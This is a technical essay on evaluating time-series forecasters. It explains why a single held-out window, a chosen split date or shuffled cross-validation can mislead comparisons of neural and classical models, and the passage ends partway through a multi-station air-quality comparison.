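# Evaluating time-series forecasters: why comparing neural and classical models on one held-out window misleads

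## What it means to say that one forecaster beats another

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as daily temperatures, monthly sales or incidents per week. Forecasting a series means using the values recorded so far, sometimes with outside information such as holidays or prices, to predict values nobody has observed yet. For decades, the people who developed forecasting methods were mainly statisticians and econometricians. Neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from data, became serious competitors to those methods much later.

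In many papers, researchers fit a neural network and a few statistical models to the earlier part of a series, forecast the last part, and declare the model with the lowest error the winner. "A beats B" can mean at least three things, which need very different amounts of evidence, so what such a result establishes depends on which meaning is intended.

### A weekly count, forecast one week ahead

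In an invented example, an IT department has recorded its weekly number of incidents for 104 weeks. This is a count series, whose values are whole numbers, never negative, and often zero. A forecast for week 92 made at the end of week 91 has week 91 as its forecast origin, which *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines as the last known data point from which forecasting begins. Its horizon, the number of steps from the origin to the value forecast, is one. A forecast for week 95 from the same origin has a horizon of four and is usually harder.

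A flexible enough model can reproduce the past, including its random variation, and still forecast badly, so the analyst has to check it on weeks that were not used to build it. The analyst could use weeks 1 to 78 as the training part, to estimate the model's parameters, and weeks 79 to 91 as the validation part, to compare settings that the fitting does not estimate, such as the size of a network. Weeks 92 to 104 would then be the test part, or held-out window, which the analyst keeps out of fitting and tuning and uses only to measure error. Dividing the series once in this way is called a single split. Rolling-origin evaluation instead repeats the forecast from many successive origins and pools the errors.

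A point forecast is a single number, such as 2 incidents, while a predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible count. For example, a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 2 assigns about 14% to no incidents, 27% to one, 27% to two, 18% to three and 14% to four or more. Two forecasters can both predict 2 but disagree widely about the chance of four or more, which the department may use to decide how many people to put on call.

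Once the count for week 92 is known, a loss function measures how bad the forecast was as a single number. The absolute error is the size of the gap between forecast and outcome, and the squared error is that gap multiplied by itself. An error metric summarises the losses over many forecasts, for example by averaging the absolute errors, and the choice of metric affects which kind of forecast scores best. The table compares two simple forecasters over the first six test weeks. The naive forecast repeats the last count, which was 3 in week 91. The other is exponential smoothing, explained below.

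| Week | Count | Naive forecast | Absolute error | Smoothing forecast | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| 93 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| 94 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 95 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.36 | 2.64 |
| 96 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| 97 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.70 | 1.30 |

The loss difference is one forecaster's loss minus the other's on the same target at the same time. In week 92 it is 2 minus 1.30, or 0.70 in favour of smoothing. Comparing forecasters is mostly a matter of interpreting a series of these differences.

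### The competitors

The naive forecast has no parameters, yet it can be very hard to beat. On a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, it is the best possible forecast in theory, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a more complex method appears to do better on such a series, it does so by chance. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier. For weekly data with a yearly pattern, the forecast for week 92 is the count from week 40.

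Exponential smoothing dates from 1944 and is still, in the words of Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a "tough benchmark". It forecasts with a weighted average of past values in which the weights shrink by a constant factor with age. The simplest version needs one line:

next forecast = α × latest count + (1 − α) × latest forecast

In the table, α is 0.3. The smoothing forecast for week 91 was 2.0 and the count was 3, so the forecast for week 92 is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 2.3. Repeating this calculation each week gives the latest count a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. Setting α to 1 gives the naive forecast. Fuller versions of smoothing add a trend and a seasonal pattern.

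ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The autoregressive part predicts the next value from recent values, and the moving-average part corrects for recent forecast errors. "Integrated" means that the model may use the changes from week to week, a step called differencing, instead of the levels. A small ARIMA model without differencing forecasts the sum of a constant, a multiple of the latest count and a multiple of the latest error. Simple exponential smoothing is equivalent to one ARIMA model, so a study that lists both may have listed nearly the same forecaster twice.

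Both methods, in their usual form, describe uncertainty with a bell curve, which gives some probability to impossible values such as 1.7 incidents or minus one. This hardly matters for a series in the thousands. For low counts, Petropoulos and colleagues consider such continuous approximations particularly inappropriate and recommend distributions over the whole numbers. Count regression uses such a distribution, centred on an expected count that it models from predictors such as last week's count and the time of year. The Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. Real counts are often more spread out than that (overdispersion), and the negative binomial distribution has an extra parameter to allow for it.

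These statistical forecasters are the classical models in the comparisons. Habit, more than mathematics, separates them from machine learning methods. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) argue in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that in much of the literature, "statistical" has meant variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and "machine learning" has meant everything else.

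A recurrent neural network processes a series one step at a time. At each step it combines the new value with its own output from the step before, called the hidden state, which serves as a running summary of the past. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train over many steps because the signal used to adjust the weights tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through time. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, addresses this with a second state that changes very little from one step to the next, as *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) explains. Gates filter what enters and leaves that state.

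A transformer takes in a window of past values without keeping a running summary. It combines them through attention, a weighted sum whose weights the network recomputes for each window. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, stress that these weights adapt to the recent path of the series even though the trained parameters stay fixed. A fitted autoregression, by contrast, gives last week's count the same weight every week.

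Most of the newest competitors are transformers that someone else has already trained. Under the working definition in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained forecaster, or time-series foundation model, is trained on data from several domains or datasets and can forecast unseen series without retraining for each new dataset. The IT department would enter its 91 weeks of data and get a forecast without fitting the model. These models have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026).

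Numbers of that size make no sense for a single short series. If each forecast uses the last four counts as inputs, the 78 training weeks yield 74 examples. Simple exponential smoothing has two parameters to estimate, α and a starting level, while one LSTM layer with 32 units has about 4,350. The usual remedy is to train on more series with a global model, which has one set of parameters estimated from all the series together, rather than a local model, which has separate parameters for each series. If 200 departments kept such records, a network could learn from nearly 15,000 examples. Januschowski and colleagues observe that local models can typically be fitted reliably only if they have few free parameters, while networks with millions can be trained globally given enough related series.

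A global model uses the same parameters for every series, but it can still forecast each department from that department's past alone. Using one function for all the series also restricts the forecasts less than it seems to. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) shows that a global algorithm can express every forecast that a local algorithm can. The distinction between global and local matters when reading small studies, because an LSTM trained on one series of 78 weeks is in an important sense a different forecaster from the same LSTM trained on thousands of series.

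### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose the analyst had stopped after week 95. The mean absolute error is then 2.25 for the naive forecast and 1.49 for exponential smoothing, so smoothing wins. After two more weeks, each with a count of 4, the naive forecast has the lower error, 1.50 against 1.52.

In its weakest sense, which we can call the window claim, "A beats B" means that A's forecasts had lower error than B's in one particular window. The window claim is true of smoothing for weeks 92 to 95, and later results can't change that, because it follows by arithmetic from eight forecasts and four counts. But it is of little use to anyone who has to forecast week 105.

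The department choosing software needs the fitted-model claim, that this model, with its current parameters, will have lower error on this series in future. A researcher usually wants the stronger method claim, that LSTMs, for example, forecast series of this kind better than exponential smoothing does. "Method" here should include the estimation procedure and the choice of estimation data as well as the model's equations, as it does in Giacomini and White's *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003), because a good model forecasts badly if its parameters are estimated imprecisely. A simpler model that is wrong in some detail may well forecast better than a correct one with too many parameters to estimate.

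Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, drew a similar distinction in classification, between choosing a classifier and choosing a learning algorithm. A company selling an instrument for classifying blood cells puts one finished classifier in it and wants the most accurate one available. A company selling a mail program that learns to filter junk has to choose a learning algorithm, because the program will go on learning from each user's messages. Dietterich treated whether an algorithm will also do well in new domains as a separate question, and perhaps the hardest. In forecasting, confusion between comparing forecasts and comparing models has persisted around the field's best-known significance test, the Diebold–Mariano test. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objected that the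 test was meant for forecasts but that much of the later literature used it on models.

In practice, the claims differ in how much could have turned out differently without making them false. The period is the obvious source of chance, and the last two rows of the table show its effect. Dietterich could assume that his examples were independent draws from a fixed population, but that assumption does not hold for weeks. A bad software release can raise the counts for a month, so neighbouring weeks often rise and fall together, and thirteen of them may carry much less information than thirteen independent draws.

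Which forecaster does better can also depend on the series. Another department may have a trend, or a long run of zeros, that suits a different forecaster, and testing on more weeks from the first department would not reveal this.

The training run matters mostly for neural models. A network starts from random weights, and changing the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can change the forecasts even when the data stay the same. Exponential smoothing in its usual form has no random step. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treat a measured score as one realisation of a random variable. They count the tuning of settings, whether by a person or a search program, among the sources of randomness.

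The analyst chooses how to tune the models, where to cut the series, how many past weeks the network takes in, which metric to report, and how to handle the week of the big outage. Another competent analyst would have chosen differently, and which model wins may depend on these choices, even though they aren't random in the way a seed is.

| Source of chance | Window claim | Fitted-model claim | Method claim |
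|---|---|---|---|
| Period | no effect | must survive it | must survive it |
| Series | no effect | no effect | must survive it |
| Training run | no effect | no effect while the parameters stay fixed | must survive it |
| Analyst's choices | no effect once window and metric are stated | must survive any made after seeing test errors | must survive them |

Real use often falls between the last two columns. Refitting a model means re-estimating its parameters at a new origin, while updating it means only giving it the newer observations, as the table of forecasts did with α held at 0.3. Hewamalage and colleagues describe refitting at each origin as usual practice for exponential smoothing and ARIMA, whereas users of machine-learning models mostly retrain only occasionally. A department that refits every week keeps replacing its fitted model, so it needs to know how the whole procedure will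 perform on its own series. If that procedure trains a network from scratch, every refit is a new training run.

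## What a single held-out window can and cannot show

In a single split of a series with T values, the analyst uses the first R values for all model building, including tuning and input scaling, and measures error only on the remaining P = T − R values. For the IT department's 104 weekly incident counts, R is 91 and P is 13.

### Two designs with one name

This definition doesn't specify which data a forecaster may use once the test part begins. In a fixed-origin design, each model forecasts all thirteen test weeks at the end of week 91, so the horizon grows from one week to thirteen. In a frozen one-step design, the analyst gives the model each new count but never refits it, and the model always forecasts one week ahead. According to Hyndsight's *Out-of-sample one-step forecasts* (2013), people trained in machine learning compute one-step forecasts on test data much more often than statisticians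 do.

The forecast origin moves every week in the frozen design, so Hewamalage and colleagues treat it as a form of rolling-origin evaluation. The design still has only a single split, because the analyst divides the data for fitting only once. In a review of out-of-sample tests, Tashman separated the choice between fixed and rolling origins from the choice between updating a model and refitting it ("recalibration").

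The two designs can give different results on the same weeks. The earlier table of naive and smoothing forecasts used the frozen design. With the origin fixed at week 91, the naive forecast is 3 for every test week and the smoothing forecast is 2.30, since the simplest version of smoothing has no trend or season. Over weeks 92 to 95, the mean absolute error is then 1.75 for the naive forecast and 1.40 for smoothing. Over weeks 92 to 97, both are exactly 1.50, whereas the frozen design put the naive forecast slightly ahead.

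A fixed-origin average also mixes errors from different horizons. The textbook passage *One-step forecasts on test data* points out that forecast variance usually grows with the horizon, so these errors have different variances. The horizons can also depend on different features of the data. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a 400-step forecast, where trend and season may matter most, while recent fluctuations may dominate at one step. With a single series, a fixed origin gives one error at each horizon, while the frozen design gives thirteen errors at horizon one and no evidence about horizon four. A department planning next week's on-call rota needs the frozen design, and one setting a quarterly budget needs something closer to the long forecast.

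### How many independent weeks a window holds

The tendency of neighbouring weeks to rise and fall together, called autocorrelation, reduces the information in a window by an amount that the analyst can calculate. Write σ² for the variance of the weekly loss differences and ρₖ for the correlation between loss differences k weeks apart. If the weeks were independent, the mean of n loss differences would have variance σ²/n. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, gives the general formula, which is equivalent to

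variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ], with the sum running from k = 1 to n − 1

The bracket adds up the correlations between all pairs of weeks. There are n − k pairs that lie k weeks apart, and each pair counts twice in the variance. Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations whose mean would have the same variance.

With first-order autocorrelation, the correlation shrinks by the same factor ρ with each further week, so ρₖ = ρᵏ. If it also dies out well within the window, the formula reduces to

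effective sample size ≈ n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

For 52 weeks and ρ = 0.6, this is 52 × 0.4/1.6 = 13. The full formula gives 13.5, so the approximation is close. For the department's thirteen test weeks, the full formula gives fewer than four.

Going from 52 observations to 13 doubles the standard error of the mean. Suppose smoothing beats the naive forecast by 0.4 incidents a week on average, and the weekly loss differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. If we treat the weeks as independent, the advantage is 2.4 standard errors, which looks convincing. With 13 effective weeks it is 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A window like this can still reveal a large advantage, one that averages more than roughly 0.6 standard deviations of the weekly difference. A network that does far worse than the naive forecast for a whole year has probably failed on that series, at least in conditions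 like that year's.

Measuring more often helps little. Zięba shows that sampling a continuous process more and more often over a fixed period raises the effective sample size only up to a limit. If the loss difference in the example followed such a process, switching from weekly to daily measurements would give seven times as many points but raise the effective sample size only from 13 to about 13.3.

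In these formulas, ρ is the autocorrelation of the loss differences, which can be quite different from that of the series itself. If two models make nearly the same mistakes, subtracting their losses removes much of what the weeks have in common. The differences may still be autocorrelated because one model is slow to react to a change. Forecasting several steps ahead is another cause. As *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) notes, the forecast horizons overlap, so one surprise affects several consecutive errors.

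Weather researchers routinely make this correction. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) applies the first-order approximation to paired score differences between AI weather models. *GraphCast* (2022) compared its neural weather model with HRES, a leading conventional forecast, twice a day throughout 2018, which gave 730 pairs of forecasts. Correcting for autocorrelation with a slightly richer model reduced the effective sample size to between 16 and 501, depending on the weather variable, altitude and horizon.

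In a small study, ρ is also hard to estimate. An estimate of 0.6 from 52 weeks has a standard error of roughly 0.11, so the true value could plausibly be 0.4 or 0.8, which would make the effective sample size 22 or 6. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) confirms that even the Diebold–Mariano test, which is meant to allow for autocorrelation, can be seriously misleading when the autocorrelation is very strong.

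### One window, one regime

The effective sample size allows for weeks that resemble their neighbours. It can't allow for conditions that never occur in the window.

Suppose incidents have run at about 2 a week for years, with independent random variation of variance 2 around that level. Two exponential smoothers compete in the frozen one-step design: a fast one with α = 0.3 and a slow one with α = 0.1. In quiet times the slow smoother is slightly better, because it averages over more weeks and chases less noise. Now let the level jump to 6 in week 92 and stay there. Both smoothers miss the jump, but the fast one closes 30% of the remaining gap each week and the slow one only 10%. The expected mean squared errors over thirteen weeks are:

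| Test window | Fast smoother | Slow smoother |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 2.35 | 2.11 |
| Jump in the first week | 4.77 | 8.16 |

Either smoother can therefore win, depending on which quarter the analyst tests. Which is better in the long run depends on how often such jumps occur. Each jump eventually adds about 53 more units of squared error to the slow smoother's total than to the fast one's, while noise adds about 0.25 less a week. The slow smoother therefore has the lower total error only if jumps are more than about 213 weeks apart, or roughly four years. A thirteen-week window with one jump or none gives almost no information about how often they occur.

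The fixed-origin design would hide the difference, because neither smoother would receive any count after the jump and both would keep forecasting about 2. In comparisons of neural and classical models, how fast a model adapts often depends on the procedure as well as the model. A classical model that the analyst refits every week can adjust its parameters after a jump, while a network with frozen weights can respond only through its inputs.

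The window can also miss a real advantage that ended before the window begins. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) simulates series of 200 observations in which an extra predictor helps only during the first 80. When each estimate used 40 observations and testing started after the first 40, a standard test detected the predictor's value in 90% of simulations. When each estimate used 80 observations, testing started just as the predictor stopped working, and the detection rate fell to 23%.

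### Choosing the split date

The analyst usually chooses where the window begins, and that choice can make one model look better when there is no real difference. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out how often this happens in a simple setting. They compared a benchmark regression with a larger one that added useless predictors. They re-estimated the coefficients of both models as each new observation arrived, so the split date determined only when they started measuring errors.

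If the extra predictors are useless and the analyst fixes the split date in advance, a test at the 5% level wrongly favours the larger model in 5% of cases. If the analyst instead tries every date between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample and reports the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable if the extra predictors are useless), that error rate rises to about 15% with one useless predictor and 22% with five. It would be far higher if the windows overlapped less. With one extra predictor, the analyst would need to require a smallest p-value below 1.3% to bring the error rate back to 5%.

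False successes are most likely when the split comes late and leaves a short test window. Searching for a split point only between 80% and 90% of the sample is enough to push the false-success rate above 10%. A real improvement is easiest to detect with an early split and a long test window. Yet common practice is to split late, and Hansen and Timmermann quote a standard textbook that advises picking a date near the end of the sample.

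They also applied the method to monthly returns on the S&P 500, a US share index, from 1926 to 2010. One model predicted returns from the default spread, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds. The evidence for it was good if testing began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, and weak for other start dates. Its smallest p-value was 0.034, which is not significant even at the 10% level after correcting for the search over start dates. A second model, based on the dividend yield, had a smallest p-value below 0.001 and remained significant after the correction. Sensitivity to the split date is therefore a reason to doubt a finding, though some findings are strong enough to remain significant once the search is taken into account.

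Rossi and Inoue studied a closely related choice, the number of observations used for estimation. Their framework covers models estimated once, re-estimated on a moving window of fixed length, or re-estimated on all data so far. In simulations with 200 observations and no real difference between the models, searching all window sizes from 30 to 170 produced false successes in 17.5% to 25.3% of cases, depending on the test. Trying only five sizes still produced them in about 13% to 15%. So even a small search can mislead an analyst, and the same effect can arise when several researchers each try one window and publish only successes.

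Their remedy is to compute the test statistic for every window size in a wide range, then use either the largest value or the average. The largest value over many windows tends to be higher than the value from a single window, so it needs a higher threshold for significance. For two models where neither is a special case of the other, the two-sided 5% threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.75 when window sizes range from 15% to 85% of the sample.

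A test based on the largest statistic across window sizes and one based on the average can support different conclusions. In a study of exchange rates, a model based on interest-rate rules beat the forecast of no change in two of nine countries with the customary window of 120 months. The test based on the largest statistic found an advantage in seven countries, and the test based on the average did so in three. A significant maximum means only that the model forecasts better at some window size, which is a weaker claim than most readers would take "beats" to mean.

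The exact percentages apply to regressions and formal tests. Many papers that compare a neural network with classical models run no test and just name the model with the lowest error, so they have no 5% false-positive rate to inflate. Two equally good models will almost never have identical errors, so one of them wins in practically every window, and an analyst who is free to move the window's date can often choose which.

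### The case for a single split

A single held-out window respects chronological order, whereas random cross-validation scatters test points through the series and may train a model on March and test it on February. Rolling-origin evaluation also respects the order, but Monahan and da Silva (2026) found in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* that switching to it changed the selected model at about a third of air-quality stations. Even with a correct split date, test values leak into the training data if the analyst smooths or rescales the whole series before dividing it.

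Training time is a stronger reason to avoid frequent refitting when a model takes hours to train, because refitting it for each of 52 test weeks means 52 training runs instead of one. It isn't a reason to prefer a single long forecast, since a frozen network can produce 52 one-step forecasts after one training run.

Holding data out also has a statistical drawback. Commenting on Hansen and Timmermann's results, Diebold argued that in the settings they study, out-of-sample comparison loses power without any added benefit, because the test uses only the errors after the split. This objection is serious for small regressions, where statisticians have good ways to compare models on the full sample. It is weaker for a network with thousands of parameters, because its fit to the training data may be very weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

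A very long window reduces the noise, but the required length is often impractical. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of forecast-error series with various degrees of correlation. For a 20% reduction in mean squared error to be significant at the 5% level, the window typically had to exceed 100 observations. When the errors had a first-order autocorrelation of 0.5 and the correlation between the models' errors was also 0.5, even a window of 160 observations required a reduction of about 25%. Shorter windows can be enough when the models' errors are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 and little autocorrelation, 80 observations were enough to detect the 20% reduction.

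In the incident example, collecting 100 effective observations at ρ = 0.6 would take about 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. A window that long would probably include several regimes, which is an advantage. But the department couldn't use any of that data for fitting, and by the end it would be testing a model with parameters estimated nearly eight years earlier.

Thousands of series can compensate for a short window if their loss differences are sufficiently independent. But series that cover the same dates may all be affected by the same recession or software failure. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) develops tests for this situation and cites the global financial crisis as an example of a shock common to many countries' forecast errors. If the loss differences of 1,000 series have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is only about as informative as that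 of ten independent series.

Staggered dates reduce this problem, and Hewamalage and colleagues accept that a fixed origin may be enough for forecasting competitions such as M3 and M4, whose series are not aligned in time. But staggering creates a different risk with a global model, because the training data for one series may cover the same crisis that falls in another's test period. Even a well-chosen collection mainly supports a claim about average performance across such series, and the department still has only thirteen test weeks of its own.

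A held-out window offers the strongest protection when it lies in the future at the time of forecasting, because nobody can tune a model on outcomes that do not exist yet. *TS-Arena* (2025) builds a public platform that registers forecasts before the outcomes occur. A window that only postdates a model's release offers less protection. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) uses both kinds of window to compare forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity. Its post-release window keeps the outcomes out of the released model's training data, but the researchers produced those forecasts after the outcomes were known, so the window cannot by itself rule out choices made after seeing them. For a separate prospective log, a scheduled job issues each 96-hour forecast while most of those hours are still in the future.

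A pretrained forecaster tested on a future window may still have been trained on earlier years of the same series. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) argues that this familiarity remains even when the test period is free of contamination. This is no problem for a department that wants next month's forecast for a series the model was trained on, but it weakens any claim that the model will do equally well on unfamiliar data. One future quarter can also be as unrepresentative as a past one, so live platforms keep collecting forecasts from new origins.

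## Rolling-origin evaluation, and how often it changes the winner

Rolling-origin evaluation can test forecasts from many origins on existing data, without waiting for new observations. Hewamalage and colleagues, who cite Tashman's 2000 review for the design, note that it is also called time series cross-validation or prequential evaluation.

### The procedure

For a series of T values, the analyst chooses a first origin R, a step s, a horizon H, and a gap g, which is zero unless data arrive late. The evaluation then runs as follows:

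1. Set the origin t to R.
2. Take as training data either every value up to t (an expanding window) or only the most recent w values (a sliding window).
3. Refit each model on the training data, or only update it with the values that have arrived since the last origin.
4. Forecast the H periods from t + g + 1 to t + g + H with each model.
5. Record every error together with its model, origin and horizon.
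6. Move t forward by s and return to step 2. Stop when the forecasts would run past T.
7. Average the errors separately for each horizon, and compare the models.

The number of origins is (T − R − g − H)/s, rounded down, plus one. The frozen one-step design for the incident counts is a special case with 13 origins. Its first origin is at week 91, its step and horizon are both one, and it updates the model without refitting it.

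The first origin sets the smallest amount of training data. Choosing an earlier first origin gives more forecasts to score, but the earliest forecasts come from models trained on little data, so a network may look worse on average than it would if trained on the longer history available today.

With an expanding window, the pooled error mixes forecasts from short and long training sets. A sliding window keeps the training length constant and drops older data from regimes that may have ended, but makes parameter estimates noisier.

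The gap between the training and test periods matters when figures are published late. If June's count only becomes available at the end of July, a forecast made that day has June as its origin, and the first month still worth forecasting is August, at horizon two. An analyst who ignores the delay gives every model a month of data that nobody would have had. Some researchers also insert a gap when data arrive on time, to make the two periods less dependent on each other.

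Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the rolling design is prone to leakage, because test values at one origin become training values at the next. Scaling and tuning therefore have to use only data up to either the current origin or the first one.

### A schedule for 120 months

Suppose a monthly series has 120 values, the first origin is month 72, and the horizon is three months. The last usable origin is month 117, because a later one would need values beyond month 120.

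| | Step of 1 month | Step of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | 46 | 16 |
| Forecasts per model | 138 | 48 |
| Errors at each horizon | 46 | 16 |
| Times each month is scored | three, except near the two ends | once |
| Fits per model, if refitted at every origin | 46 | 16 |

Both schedules score forecasts for the same 48 months. The shorter step triples the number of forecast errors but adds no new outcomes, so the 46 overlapping origins provide far less evidence than 46 independent tests would. Any significance test has to account for the overlap.

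The shorter step is still useful, because the longer one tests each horizon on only some months of the year. If month 1 is January, a step of three tests one-month-ahead forecasts only on January, April, July and October, and three-month-ahead forecasts only on March, June, September and December. For a series with a yearly pattern, a difference between the horizons might then only reflect the difference between those months. With a step of one, every horizon is tested on every month of the year.

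If the data arrive a month late, the schedule loses one origin, leaving 45 with a one-month step or 15 with a three-month step. If 46 training runs are too many, an analyst can keep the one-month step and refit only every twelve months, which takes four fits (at months 72, 84, 96 and 108). The models still receive each new value between refits.

### How often to refit

Whether four fits are a fair substitute for 46 depends on how quickly a fitted model loses accuracy. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested this on two sets of retail sales data: 28,298 daily series from the M5 forecasting competition and 15,053 weekly series from the newer VN1 competition. The ten models, all global, were five neural networks and five other machine-learning methods. Zanotti used an expanding window, a step of one and a test period of a year, and varied only the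 time between refits, from one week to a year.

Refitting less often barely changed the accuracy of point forecasts on the daily series, and on the weekly series periodic refitting was significantly better than refitting every week. Models that Zanotti fitted only once generally lost less than 5% in accuracy, though CatBoost, one of the tree-based methods, was less stable than the rest. Refitting less often harmed predictive distributions slightly more. On the daily series they got steadily worse as refits became rarer, but by no more than 5 or 6% over the year.

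Refitting monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, but the neural networks' savings on the daily data levelled off at around half.

In a follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), Zanotti added 4,227 daily series from the M4 competition and measured how much the forecast for a given date changes from one origin to the next. Forecasts were at least as stable, and often more so, when the models were refitted less often. Zanotti also cites a 2024 study by Spiliotis and Petropoulos, who found that updating exponential smoothing less often did not harm its accuracy, so the result isn't limited to global models.

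This weakens the argument for using a single split to save compute. Retraining a network at every weekly origin for a year takes 52 training runs, but four, one per quarter, are probably enough. However, Zanotti attributes the results to stable demand in both retail datasets. An average over thousands of stable series is poor evidence about a series whose level triples overnight, where retraining may matter a great deal.

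### When ordinary cross-validation works

Bergmeir and Benítez point out in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* that if only the end of a series is reserved for testing, most of the data is never used for testing. K-fold cross-validation, the standard method outside forecasting, uses every observation for testing. The analyst shuffles the observations into K groups and tests the model on each group after fitting it to the others.

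Shuffled cross-validation on a time series shuffles rows, each holding one week's count and the earlier counts the model uses as inputs. It then tests the model on week 30 after fitting it to rows from before and after that week, which looks like cheating.

*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that standard K-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models, whose only inputs are past values of the series, provided that their errors are uncorrelated. Intuitively, each row's inputs then already contain everything the other rows could reveal about the value being predicted. The remaining error is unrelated to the errors in the training rows, so it doesn't matter whether those rows come earlier or later. A neural network that takes in a fixed window of past values is purely autoregressive.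 Exponential smoothing and ARIMA models with a moving-average part are not, because they also depend on their own earlier errors.

If a model misses some of the structure, its errors are correlated, and a flexible model can use the training rows next to a test row to reduce its error on that row. In the extreme case of a random walk whose steps have variance 1, no forecaster can get the one-step mean squared error below 1. But if a flexible model takes the date as an input and is tested with shuffled cross-validation, its training data usually include the values on both sides of each test point. Averaging those two values gives a mean squared error of only 0.5, so the model appears twice as good as the best possible forecaster. It loses this advantage in real forecasting, where the later value is not yet known.

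Caceres and Hyndman wrote an R function that cross-validates autoregressive neural networks and tests for correlation left over in the errors. If the test finds any, they advise against using the cross-validated errors, which can be too low.

Shuffled folds cause another problem when a series changes over time, because they let a model train on the new regime before it is tested on the old one. In real use, a model has to forecast each new regime without having trained on it. Blocked cross-validation keeps neighbouring rows in the same fold, and other variants also delete the training rows closest to the test rows. These changes reduce the first problem but not this one, because some of the training data still come after the test data.

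Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared eleven procedures for estimating a model's error on later data. They applied each procedure to only the first 70% of each series. They then refitted the model on that whole 70%, measured its actual error on the remaining 30%, and checked which estimate was closest.

On artificial series whose behaviour never changed, cross-validation estimated forecast error better than a single holdout. On 62 real series, the most accurate procedure was repeated holdout, which picks ten origins at random, trains on the stretch before each and tests on the stretch after it. Of the real series, 31 were stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and autocorrelation stayed constant, and 31 were not. Ordinary cross-validation was the best procedure for the stationary series and among the worst for the others. It tended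 to underestimate the error, while the procedures that preserved time order tended to overestimate it. The 2020 version by Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič covers 174 real series and again supports repeated holdout for non-stationary series.

The single holdout did nearly as well as repeated holdout on the real series, and better than the textbook rolling design in blocks. One likely reason is that the block design's first origin came after only a tenth of the available data, while repeated holdout always trained on a much longer stretch. Estimating one model's error is also easier than ranking several models, because estimates that are nearly right for each model can still put them in the wrong order, although estimates that are too high for all of them can still give the right one.

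### A reversal at one station

A claim about model rankings at a single monitoring station prompted the largest direct test of how much the evaluation design matters. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) made the claim in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, using 2,350 daily measurements of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) from Elche in south-eastern Spain. They forecast PM10 one to seven days ahead with the naive forecast, SARIMA (an ARIMA model with seasonal terms, here for a weekly pattern), and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They measured skill, defined as one minus the ratio of a model's error to the naive forecast's error, so a model with positive skill beat the naive forecast.

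On a single split, with training data from 2017 to 2022 and test data from 2023, XGBoost had a skill of 0.23 to 0.30 at every horizon. In a rolling-origin evaluation with monthly refits from 2020 to 2023, its average skill one day ahead was −0.19, and it failed to beat the naive forecast in 34 of 47 months. It clearly beat the naive forecast only at horizons of five days or more. SARIMA's average skill was positive at every horizon, between 0.03 and 0.20, and always higher than XGBoost's.

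This is weaker evidence of a reversal than the title suggests. García Crespi and colleagues report no SARIMA result for the single split, so it isn't clear that XGBoost was ever ahead of SARIMA. The two designs also covered different periods. XGBoost may have forecast 2023 unusually well, in which case the result comes from the choice of test period and has little to do with refitting or moving the origin.

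### The same comparison at 790 stations

Monahan and da Silva tested the same three kinds of model on data from 425 European background stations, which sit away from traffic and industry, and 365 monitors in the United States. To remove the difference in test periods, they scored both designs on the same days at each station, using forecasts one to seven days ahead from the start of each month in the last two years of data. They refitted the models every month in the rolling design and fitted them once in the single split.

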